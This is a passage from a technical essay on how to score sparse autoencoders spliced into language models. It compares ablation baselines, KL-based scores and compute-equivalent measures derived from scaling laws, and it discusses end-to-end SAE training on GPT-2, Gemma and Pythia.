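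On the residual stream, mean-ablation can reduce the denominator only to a limited extent. With the same vector at every position, the model makes the same prediction everywhere, and the best such prediction gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. The loss therefore can't go below the entropy of those frequencies. Mendoza-Smith puts that entropy in the low double digits of bits for the Pile with Pythia-70M's tokeniser, and 10 bits is 6.9 nats. The invented baseline of 7 nats in the earlier example is thus about as low as any constant vector could achieve on such text, and the resulting score of 80% is about as strict as this kind of baseline allows.

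Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't report mean-ablated losses, but some of their sparsest SAEs come close to mean-ablation. An SAE with almost no active features outputs little more than its constant bias, and the constant with the lowest squared error is the mean. On the MLP output at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, an SAE with an L0 of 0.2 gives a loss of 2.677 nats and scores 42% against zero-ablation. Using that loss as a rough mean-ablated baseline lowers the score of a gated SAE with an L0 of 45 from 89% to 81%.

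Mean-ablation can fail as a baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that mean-ablating the attention output in layer 27 lowered the loss, which they attribute to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's pretraining data. This effect also explains why SAEs at that site scored above 100%. One SAE with an L0 that rounds to zero reached 122%, with a loss of 2.426 nats compared with the original model's 2.543.

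Using 2.426 as the mean-ablated loss would make the denominator negative and reverse the ranking. The SAE with the lowest spliced loss, 2.397 nats, would score −25%, while one with a loss of 2.512 would score 74%. No percentage is meaningful at a site where ablation lowers the model's loss, so a paper should report the losses instead.

Resample-ablation, a third option, overwrites the activation with one from another, randomly chosen text. Later layers then receive a realistic vector, which neither zero-ablation nor mean-ablation guarantees, but it carries specific information about the wrong text. On the residual stream, this could push the loss well above the mean-ablated level, because the model would be predicting the continuation of a different text. The same replacement would then score better because the baseline loss is higher.

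### The 2024 exchange over the baseline

When the gated-SAE paper appeared, Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on scaling SAEs, questioned its zero-ablation baseline in an online discussion. In his experiments, zero-ablation had completely destroyed the model's predictions, so he doubted that recovering 90% of the loss meant much. He guessed that GPT-2 would "recover" about 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, despite having only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. He suggested expressing the damage from substitution as lost training compute instead.

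Published losses for smaller models support his guess. Mendoza-Smith gives a loss of 3.44 nats for Pythia-70M, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues give 1.97 for Pythia-2.8B, which is 40 times as large. An SAE that raised the large model's loss to the small model's would score between 83% and 94%, depending on which layer's residual stream was zero-ablated for the baseline. The comparison is rough because the small model was tested with contexts of 128 tokens and the large one with 2,048. Longer contexts would probably lower the small model's loss and so raise the score.

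Two of the gated-SAE paper's authors largely agreed with Gao. One preferred mean-ablation, especially for the residual stream, but argued that the choice didn't matter for their paper because they were comparing gated SAEs with ordinary ones, and a different baseline would only rescale the results. The other said they had kept zero-ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, but also because it was easier to explain, since mean-ablation requires saying what the mean is taken over. This author added that a revised version would list all the losses so that readers could scale them as they liked.

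The argument about rescaling is correct for SAEs at one site. With the model, text and positions fixed, the score is $1 - \Delta/D$, where $\Delta$ is the SAE's loss rise and $D$ is the rise from ablation. As long as $D$ is positive, a smaller $\Delta$ gives a higher score. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' main finding is that gated SAEs need about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for comparable fidelity. This also holds if the baseline changes, because two SAEs with equal scores on one baseline have equal scores on any other.

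Rescaling can make a large difference in loss look small. On the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 29.5 scored 98.7% and a gated SAE with an L0 of 31.8 scored 99.6%. The scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the ordinary SAE raises the loss by 0.358 nats, more than three times the gated SAE's 0.106.

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this compression by plotting one minus the score, which is $\Delta/D$. The ratio between two SAEs' plotted values is then the ratio between their loss rises. On a logarithmic axis, a different baseline would only move the whole curve up or down.

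The argument fails for averages over several sites, because each site has its own $D$. For example, two hypothetical training methods could be scored with the layer 13 baselines from the table. Method A raises the loss by 0.10 nats on the residual stream and 0.02 on the MLP output, and method B raises it by 0.30 and 0.01. Method A has the smaller average loss increase, 0.06 nats against 0.155. But its average score is 78%, while method B's is 88%, because dividing by the tiny MLP $D$ gives the MLP output much more weight. Switching from zero-ablation to mean-ablation would change these weights and could change which method scores higher.

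### A 2026 protocol

*SAEBench* and Mendoza-Smith still score SAEs against zero-ablation. Mendoza-Smith adds a third run to the two in the splicing test, with the residual stream at the chosen layer set to zero. All three runs use the same 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens from the Pile, and the loss excludes padding. The score is $(L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}})/(L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}})$, which equals loss recovered because the numerator and denominator both have their signs reversed.

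The released configuration also specifies the exact site and whether the substitution covers padding positions. Most results are averages over three SAEs trained with different random seeds.

Mendoza-Smith's Expander SAE restricts each feature's decoder direction to a few non-zero entries to save storage. On Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version has 293 times fewer learned decoder values than a standard SAE, and the paper says it retains 84% of the standard SAE's loss recovered. That percentage is the ratio of the Expander SAE's score at layer 12, 0.828, to the standard SAE's, 0.983.

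The original and zero-ablated losses at that layer are 2.29 and 15.98 nats, so the scores can be converted back to nats. The standard SAE raises the loss by about 0.23 nats and the compressed one by about 2.35. "Retaining 84%" therefore means a loss increase ten times as large, and with the compressed SAE the typical probability of the true token falls to about a tenth of its original value. The compression may still be worthwhile for some purposes, but the percentage gives a poor idea of how much it raises the loss.

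### Scaling the KL divergence

The KL divergence can be scaled in the same way:

$$\text{KL recovered} = 1 - \frac{KL(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{spliced})}{KL(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{ablated})}$$

Neither divergence can be negative, so this score never exceeds 100%. The denominator is positive whenever the ablation changes the predictions. An SAE at the last attention layer of Gemma-7B recovers 127% of the loss, but its KL score would be below 100% because the SAE changed the predictions.

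The KL score still depends on the baseline. Zeroing the residual stream produces a fixed prediction that is far from the original model's, so the denominator is large and a mediocre replacement can score well. The KL score also doesn't make results from different sites any more comparable.

### Scores with similar names

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, uses a score called $CE_{rec}$ that involves no ablation:

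$$CE_{rec} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}}} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{orig}}}$$

A score of 1 again means no rise in loss, but 0 means the loss has doubled. The replacement that raised the loss from 2 to 3 nats scores 50% here, after scoring 91% against zero-ablation and 80% against mean-ablation. According to the log, its values should not be compared with ablation-based scores, and differences in the original loss also affect comparisons between models, since the same rise of 0.5 nats gives 75% for a model with a loss of 2 and 87.5% for a model with a loss of 4.

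Two SAEs on the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M, each with 64 active features, show why the warning is needed. One scores 0.836 in the log, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.758 to 0.882. Mendoza-Smith reports 0.947 for the other, a standard SAE. With an original loss of 3.44 and a zero-ablated loss of 12.73, a score of 0.947 means a loss rise of 0.49 nats, which is 0.857 on the log's scale. The results are therefore nearly the same on one scale, although the SAEs differ in width and training data.

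### What a paper has to report

A reader can turn any ablation-based score $s$ back into a loss rise if the paper gives both reference losses:

$$L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{orig}} = (1 - s)(L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{orig}})$$

The score also needs enough decimal places. For the layer 13 residual stream of Gemma-7B, rounding the score to the nearest percent leaves the loss rise uncertain by ±0.14 nats, which is more than the entire loss rise from the gated SAE in the table. Rounding to two decimal places of a percent reduces the uncertainty to ±0.0014 nats.

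A paper that uses mean-ablation has to report the usual test settings, the data used to compute the mean, and whether each token position had its own mean. The simplest approach is to publish the original, spliced and ablated losses for every SAE, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did, so readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

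## Reading the loss gap as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed expressing the loss rise as the pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. When they spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zero-ablation, so the same loss rise can look almost perfect or very bad depending on the scale.

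The compute-equivalent score is the fraction of the original model's training compute needed to train a model to the spliced model's loss. Researchers can find it from a scaling law fitted to separately trained models, or by comparing the spliced model with earlier checkpoints of the original model.

### Inverting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

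$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Their estimates were $E = 1.69$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget can pay for a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for longer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. It makes $N$ grow as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With those substitutions, both shrinking terms fall as the same power of compute:

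$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.62} = 0.154$$

Dividing this relation for the spliced loss by the same relation for the original loss gives the score:

$$\text{compute-equivalent score} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{orig}} - E}{L_{\text{spliced}} - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ cancel, so the score depends only on the two losses, the floor and the exponent. Since $1/\gamma$ is about 6.5, a 1% increase in the difference between the loss and the floor is equivalent to losing about 6% of the training compute.

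The same rise in loss therefore lowers the score much more for a strong model than for a weak one. Suppose splicing raises the loss by 0.1 nats. If the original model is 0.3 nats above the floor, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.4 and the score is $0.75^{6.5}$, or about 15%. If the original model is 1.0 nats above the floor, the score is $(1/1.1)^{6.5}$, or about 54%.

The formula also shows how 98.2% and 10% can describe the same SAE. Suppose zero-ablation raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, which is an invented figure but an ordinary one for the residual stream. Recovering 98.2% would then mean that the SAE raised the loss by 0.18 nats. A score of 10% means that the gap above the floor grew by a factor of $10^{0.154}$, or 1.43. Both scores fit the same loss increase if GPT-4 was originally about 0.42 nats above the floor.

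### How far the answer moves with the fit

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the 2022 estimates by reading the data points off one of the original figures and refitting the formula to 240 of them. The original fit was poor, partly because Hoffmann's team had let their optimiser stop too early, which they later confirmed. The new estimates were $E = 1.8172$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, which give $\gamma = 0.178$.

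Rounding also made the published formula's loss predictions less accurate, but it has little effect on $\gamma$. The unrounded 2022 exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give a $\gamma$ of 0.155. A third fit, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), uses models trained on C4, a large collection of web text. It has a floor of about 1.87 and a $\gamma$ of 0.176.

These are the scores that the three fits give for a loss rise of 0.1 nats:

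| Fit | Floor $E$ | $\gamma$ | Score if the original loss is 2.0 | Score if the original loss is 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.155 | 16% | 62% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.178 | 9% | 63% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.869 | 0.176 | 4% | 62% |

The choice of fit hardly matters for the weaker model, but it changes the stronger model's score by a factor of four, mostly because of the floor. Starting from the first row, the re-estimated exponent alone would raise the score from 16% to 21%, while the re-estimated floor alone would lower it to 6%. Besiroglu and colleagues give their floor a standard error of 0.03. Moving the floor by that much in either direction, with the exponent fixed, changes the 9% to 6% or 12%. The score is therefore least certain for the strongest models, where a small loss rise is hardest to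 interpret without the score.

The floor also depends on the text and the tokeniser, so the C4 row is an estimate of a different quantity. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer predictions per page, and each is harder. Someone who measures a loss rise on OpenWebText but takes the floor from a fit to another dataset is combining losses on two different scales, and when the model's loss is near the floor, the mismatch could easily be larger than the loss rise.

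Scaling laws are also less reliable outside the range of the models they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to a set of the original runs, and it described all of them well. The paper then fitted the formula to only the runs that used less compute and predicted the rest, the largest of which used 50 times the compute of any run in the fit. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve in the relation between compute and loss, which makes projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones.

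This is a smaller problem for the compute-equivalent score than for forecasting. A spliced model usually has a higher loss than the original, so it matches a model trained with less compute. A developer who has already trained some of these smaller-compute models can interpolate between them. The problem is serious for an outsider who wants to score an SAE in a large model but only has a scaling law fitted to small ones.

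### Using the model's own training curve

Bushnaq and colleagues calculate their version, "pretraining compute recovered", without fitting a scaling law. They take the validation loss of the altered model and find the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. Each training step uses the same amount of compute, so if the original model reached that loss after 27% of its steps, it had used 27% of its training compute.

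Their original model has 67 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, which makes about 52 billion tokens. They altered its weights instead of its activations, splitting each weight matrix into simple subcomponents and training a second network to predict how important each one is for each token. The results depend on which subcomponents stay active:

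| Active subcomponents | Loss (nats) | Compute recovered | Training tokens at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 52 billion |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% | 43 billion |
| Each at a random strength between its predicted importance and full | 2.84 | 26.9% | 14 billion |
| Only those with a predicted importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 6.2 billion |
| Only those with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 4.2 billion |

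The first 0.01 nats of added loss is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the training compute, while the last 0.08 nats is equivalent to losing less than 4%. The loss was falling very slowly by the end of training, so scores near 100% are very sensitive to small differences in loss. Because the losses are rounded to two decimal places, the first row of subcomponents could have added anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 0.02 nats.

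The re-estimated scaling law would give much higher scores for the four altered versions: 94%, 47%, 28% and 19%. Some of the disagreement may come from the different text and tokeniser, but the way the model was trained must also matter. It saw about 780 tokens per parameter, while the compute-optimal ratio under the re-estimated law is around 20. Late in training, the model's size was limiting it, and more data lowered the loss very little. A slightly higher loss therefore corresponds to much less training compute.

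The learning-rate schedule, by contrast, probably makes the 26.9% score too high. Bushnaq and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which starts with large updates to the weights and gradually shrinks them, and much of the benefit comes once the updates are small. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one trained on the same number of tokens with a schedule of that length. A fresh run could therefore have reached 2.84 nats with fewer than 14 billion tokens.

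Hoffmann and colleagues saw clear harm once the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. At the 82.4% point, the schedule was 21% longer than the training so far, so the bias should be small, but at the 26.9% point it was 3.7 times as long.

### Models trained past the compute optimum

Overtraining is now common. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. The 20-to-1 ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Older models such as GPT-3 were undertrained, with only one or two tokens per parameter.

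For such models, "the fraction of the original model's compute" can mean several things. Take a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. The re-estimated law predicts a loss of 2.26 nats, with 0.357 due to the model's size and 0.085 due to its limited data. A replacement that adds 0.1 nats then has at least four scores:

| The spliced model's loss matches that of | Score |
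|---|---|
| A compute-optimal model, as a share of the compute-optimal budget for the original loss | 32% |
| A compute-optimal model, as a share of the compute actually spent | 9% |
| A model of the same size trained on fewer tokens | 12% |
| A smaller model trained on the same number of tokens | 49% |

The 9% is so low because even the undamaged model would score only 29%, meaning a compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss with 29% of the training compute. The training-curve method would give 12% if the schedule didn't distort it. All four numbers are legitimate, but a paper that reports one has to specify which comparison it used.

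This is one reason why the published comparison with GPT-4 is loose. Bushnaq and colleagues say their method compares favourably with the SAE of Gao and colleagues because it recovers 8% to 27% of the training compute when it decomposes the whole model, while the SAE recovered 10% when it replaced one layer. They add that the comparison assumes the two models were about equally compute-optimal, which may be false.

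The models also differ greatly in strength. A 67-million-parameter model's loss is much further above the loss floor than GPT-4's, so each 0.1 nats of added loss corresponds to less lost compute, which raises the small model's score. Its heavy overtraining lowers that score. I see no way to tell from the published numbers whether these effects roughly cancel or one dominates, so the comparison is weak evidence that one method is more faithful than the other.

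### The case against a linear loss scale

Lucius Bushnaq, one of that paper's lead authors, had argued for a compute scale in an earlier online discussion. He wrote that almost all SAE papers report losses on a linear scale, which hides how bad the damage is. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the easy gains in prediction come first and the later ones take much more compute. An SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat.

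A loss of 1.5 nats is below the minimum loss in all three fits above, so they don't apply to his first example. They do support the general point. Under the re-estimated law, a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 nats is equivalent to keeping 0.06% of the training compute, while a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to keeping 38%.

Bushnaq estimated that splicing one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually left a model with the loss of one trained on less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He extrapolated this from Hoffmann's scaling curves at optimal compute. The best score he knew of was the 10% for GPT-4. He guessed that most SAEs would fall between 1% and 10%, and said he would be surprised if any had reached 50%, except on a model so weak that it had little performance to lose. He couldn't rule out a better result, because he had found most papers' scores hard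 to convert.

Some published losses allow a rough check of Bushnaq's guess. On the layer 13 residual stream of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' ordinary SAE raised the loss of 2.543 nats by 0.358, and their gated SAE raised it by 0.106. The re-estimated law gives scores of about 11% and 47% for these increases, compared with 98.7% and 99.6% for loss recovered. The 0.86-nat rise from Gemma Scope reconstructions in Gemma 2 2B would give 2% to 3% if that model's loss were a full nat above the floor, and less if it were closer. The law was fitted to different text with a different tokeniser, so only the rough size of these scores is meaningful. They suggest that Bushnaq's guess is reasonable for ordinary SAEs and somewhat pessimistic for the best gated ones.

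Bushnaq thought that KL divergence had the same weakness. He suggested that destroying 95% of GPT-2's internal circuits might change its predictions considerably, while GPT-4 might still get most common tokens roughly right after losing the same share. The same KL divergence would then mean much more destruction in GPT-4. This is a thought experiment, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement of how many circuits a given KL divergence corresponds to. The scaling law supports the narrower claim that when KL divergence is close to the rise in loss, as it often is, the same value corresponds to losing a larger share of training compute in a stronger model.

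The loss gap is easier to picture when compared with the gap between real models in the same family. When Joseph Bloom released his GPT-2 small SAEs, he called their reconstruction pretty good because splicing in any one of them raised the loss from about 3.3 nats to at most 3.6. A reader replied that, from memory, 0.3 nats was roughly the difference between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B on the Pile. The larger model has almost seven times as many parameters.

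Bloom welcomed the comparison and offered to amend his claim to say that the scores were pretty good only relative to his earlier results. Another commenter guessed that something like the reader's comparison was probably true, but noted that the two sets of losses came from different text and different tokenisers. GPT-2 small is also the smallest model in its family, so there is no weaker GPT-2 model to compare it with. The commenter expected later work to put SAEs into GPT-2 Medium and Large and compare those with the smaller models.

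The reader's memory was about right. Pythia 2.8B and 410M trained on the same number of tokens, so the data term cancels, and the re-estimated law predicts a loss difference of 0.24 nats. But the comparison probably overstates the damage to GPT-2 small, which is a much weaker model than Pythia 2.8B. Under that law, a rise in loss from 3.3 to 3.6 nats would leave GPT-2 small with about 36% of its training compute, whereas going from Pythia 2.8B to 410M leaves about 15%.

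### Cost, precision and differences between sites

The gated-SAE researchers had reservations when Gao first suggested the compute scale to them. One objected that it was resource-intensive because calculating it requires information about smaller models, not just the SAE and the model it was trained on. Gao answered that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. This is a good answer for a developer, who usually has such runs from planning the large model. It helps outside researchers less, because they may have only two or three released sizes, each overtrained by a different amount.

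Another author liked the idea but thought it was hard to make the scaling laws precise enough. The table of fits supports this for strong models. The training-curve method doesn't need a scaling law, but it needs checkpoints from throughout training or a record of the loss on suitable text over that time, and many developers publish neither.

The first author also complained that scores don't transfer between sites, since an attention SAE barely affects the loss while a residual-stream SAE affects it a lot. Gao replied that any score based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model hold different amounts of important information. The gated SAEs at layer 13 of Gemma-7B show what the compute scale does and doesn't fix. These are approximate scores from the re-estimated law:

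| Site | Loss recovered by the SAE | Compute-equivalent score with the SAE | Compute-equivalent score with the site zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 99.6% | 47% | about 0% |
| MLP output | 76.4% | 92% | 71% |
| Attention output | 63.8% | 96% | 90% |

The compute scale ranks the three SAEs by the damage they do, while loss recovered reverses that order. But deleting the attention output still scores 90% on the compute scale, so an attention SAE that scores 96% may have captured little of what that layer does. The objector conceded that one could rescale the compute score by the effect of ablation, much as loss recovered does. Doing so would again require choosing a baseline.

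Like loss recovered, the compute-equivalent score ranks SAEs at the same site in the same order as the loss gap does. It is useful for judging whether the damage is large and for comparing models of different strength.

Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that few papers report this measure and that they knew of only one other method with a published value, the GPT-4 SAE. More papers cite the 10% figure than use the measure. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the figure as a reason to doubt the accuracy of SAEs, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* cites it as a reason to adapt the language model to the SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026), which tests a new training method on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, still reports loss recovered against zero-ablation, following *SAEBench*.

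### Whether a damaged large model resembles a smaller one

The score matches two models only on their average loss. If a replacement leaves 95% of predictions unchanged and adds 2 nats to the loss on each of the rest, the average loss rises by 0.1 nats. A smaller model that is slightly worse on almost every prediction could have the same average loss, and it would get the same score.

There is some informal evidence that SAEs increase the loss unevenly across data points. In the discussion of Bloom's SAEs, one participant recalled an earlier experiment on a single layer of GPT-2 small in which the loss stayed similar on most data points but rose on a very long tail. The participant gave no numbers, and a smaller model might have a long tail too.

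KL divergence could help settle this. Two models with the same loss can have very different KL divergences from the original, and even retraining the original from a different random initialization would produce somewhat different predictions. If a spliced model had a much lower KL divergence from the original than a smaller model with the same loss, it would be a better copy than its compute-equivalent score implies. The test requires only the smaller model and a vocabulary shared with the original.

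Average loss also doesn't show which abilities survive. A spliced GPT-4 might keep facts that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned, or it might fail at long chains of reasoning that the smaller model could manage. One participant in Bushnaq's discussion suggested measuring the drop in each category of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Bushnaq thought researchers should also talk to the degraded model to find out how it is worse. Bushnaq and colleagues later compared text from their decomposed model with text from the original and found similar behaviour in most cases, even though most of their settings recovered less than 27% of the compute. Because their model is so small, this is weak evidence about what a large one would keep.

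Some researchers doubt that a low score matters much. One person replying to Bushnaq argued that SAEs can be useful despite a big loss of effective compute, and that people should judge them by their performance on practical tasks. In the discussion of Bloom's SAEs, another participant argued that the comparison with smaller models makes sense only if the aim is a replacement that works on all text. Explaining a narrow behaviour or monitoring a model for lies doesn't require such a replacement.

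The reader who had made the Pythia comparison answered that almost any replacement can reconstruct the activations perfectly on a small enough set of inputs, and its features could still be meaningless on a new prompt. He expected a model to use a limited number of general algorithms across many tasks, so an SAE that had found them should do well on the whole range of text. The other side found it just as plausible that large models use a huge number of crude, specialised rules, in which case an SAE could describe some of them correctly and still score poorly overall.

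## Training replacements to lower the spliced loss

Reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict how much damage a replacement does, so some researchers train replacements on the spliced model's predictions instead. This is called end-to-end training, and it can cut the loss rise by more than half. However, a low loss rise is then weaker evidence that the replacement is a good copy, because training aimed to reduce that rise and may have done so without improving the copy.

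### The objective and its gradient

Most versions of end-to-end training minimise some form of

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) + \beta\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the original and spliced next-token distributions, $S(f)$ is the sparsity penalty, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. With $\beta = 0$, only the output matters. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

To change the SAE, training has to work out how each entry of $\hat{x}$ affects the predictions:

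1. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the spliced logits is $q - p$, so a token that is now too probable gets pushed down and one that is too improbable gets pushed up.
2. Backpropagation carries this signal back through the later layers, which multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian. The gradient at the site is $J^\top(q - p)$, plus similar terms from later positions that read this one through attention.
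3. From $\hat{x}$ back to the SAE's weights, the calculation is the same as in ordinary training.

For a small error $\delta$, the gradient of the KL term at the site is about $G\delta$, where $G$ is the sensitivity matrix from the earlier section on unequal damage. The gradient of the reconstruction error is $2\delta$. Training on reconstruction error therefore corrects the SAE's output in every direction, while training on the KL term corrects it only in directions that affect the predictions. In the example with 1,000 dimensions of which 10 matter, the KL gradient is zero in the other 990. The KL term therefore doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct those 990 dimensions, but it also doesn't stop the output from drifting away from the true activation in them.

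### Why it costs more

Training an SAE on reconstruction error requires only activations. A researcher can run the model only up to the site, shuffle the activations from many texts, and use them to train several SAEs. End-to-end training requires whole sequences in order, a full run of the original model, a run of the spliced model, and a backward pass through the later layers.

Karvonen considers six SAEs at a middle layer. Two forward passes and a backward pass take about four times as much compute as one forward pass. Running the whole model instead of half doubles that, and running it separately for each SAE multiplies it by six. Collecting activations can therefore take up to 48 times as much compute. Total training time grows by less, because part of it is spent on the SAE itself.

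Braun and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small, training on the output took longer than training an ordinary SAE, but the gap was smaller at later layers, where gradients pass through fewer layers. At layer 2, training on the output took 12 hours 24 minutes, against 3 hours 45 minutes for an ordinary SAE. At layer 10, it took 10 hours 12 minutes, against 5 hours 19 minutes.

### End-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small

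Braun and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on the residual stream, each on about 410 million tokens with an L1 sparsity penalty. The first kind minimised reconstruction error at the site and the second minimised KL divergence. The third minimised KL divergence plus the reconstruction error at later layers:

$$\frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the original and spliced models' activations at layer $k$. These are the loss rises for SAEs with roughly similar L0, which stands in brackets:

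| Layer | Reconstruction error | KL only | KL plus later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 6, for any L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end methods raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. Extra compute does not seem to explain the gap, because training the ordinary SAE on twice as much text, or widening it from 46,080 to 76,800 features, did not noticeably improve its results.

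One finding at layer 10 shows how an end-to-end SAE can legitimately improve by ignoring variation that barely affects the model's output. The direction in which activations vary most at that layer mainly separates the first position in a text from all the others. The SAE with the later-layer term reproduced the component along this direction almost perfectly at the first position (a correlation of 0.996) and badly elsewhere (0.262). When Braun and colleagues replaced this component in the original model with one from another text, at every position after the first, the KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any other of the 30 highest-variance directions.

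The model hardly uses the exact value of that component, so a replacement that gets it wrong raises the loss only slightly. The ordinary SAE reproduced it accurately and had 593 features in a cluster pointing away from that direction, while the end-to-end SAE had two.

### How the activations drift

At layer 6, an SAE with an L0 of 27.5 trained only on KL divergence raised the loss by 0.144 nats, almost exactly as much as the ordinary SAE with an L0 of 69.4. But its reconstruction was much worse at layer 6 and at every later layer, so the spliced model was reaching similar predictions through different intermediate activations.

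Length accounts for part of the difference. Excluding the first position, the KL-only SAE's outputs at layer 6 were on average 0.31 times as long as the true activations, compared with 0.92 for the ordinary SAE. At layer 10 the KL-only figure was 0.15. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, so a shortened vector with the right direction gives those blocks nearly the same input. The L1 penalty probably encourages the shortening, since weaker feature activations reduce the penalty and normalisation removes most of the shortening's effect on the output.

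The shortened vector still changes the computation, because each later block adds its output to the stream at the usual size. When the stream is at 0.31 of its usual length, that output counts for about three times as much as it should. Braun and colleagues also compared the activations after removing the differences in length. The end-to-end SAEs did much better on this comparison, but the overall pattern stayed the same, so the directions of the activations had changed too.

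Karvonen also found, in Gemma 2 2B, that fine-tuning an SAE on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same validation loss as fine-tuning on KL divergence plus reconstruction error, but significantly worse reconstruction error. Comparing only the rise in loss would therefore give no reason to prefer either SAE.

The random seed also matters more for KL-only SAEs. Braun and colleagues found that two KL-only SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different features, while two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. Evidently, many sets of features can produce the same output distribution. Adding the later-layer term made the features consistent across seeds again and brought late-layer reconstruction errors close to the ordinary SAE's, with a small increase in L0.

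Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the later-layer term can reward an SAE for preserving information the model doesn't use, which end-to-end training was supposed to prevent. SAEs trained with this term also produced output vectors that were too short, with 0.56 of the true length at layer 6.

It is also doubtful that end-to-end features influence the model more. Lee and Heimersheim added feature directions to layer 6 activations and measured the KL divergence. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the KL-only features had the least effect. This surprised them because the training is meant to find the features that matter most for prediction. They suggest that the KL-only features are spread more evenly over all directions. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs then preserve more of the model's performance.

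Braun and colleagues considered whether their method is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They answer that an explanation of a network should explain as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to optimise for that directly. This is a good defence of the training method, but it doesn't make the loss rise an independent test again. For an end-to-end SAE, a small loss rise mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, whereas an ordinary SAE isn't trained directly to achieve one.

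### Fine-tuning for the last 25 million tokens

Karvonen showed that most of the gain doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. He trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual, then switched for the final 25 million tokens to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, KL\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{KL}$$

and recalculated $\alpha$ for every batch. The two terms then have equal size and their combined value equals the reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty from the first phase keeps roughly the right weight. (Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, or the KL divergence would cancel out.) A fixed weight would need separate tuning for each case, because the ratio of the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations.

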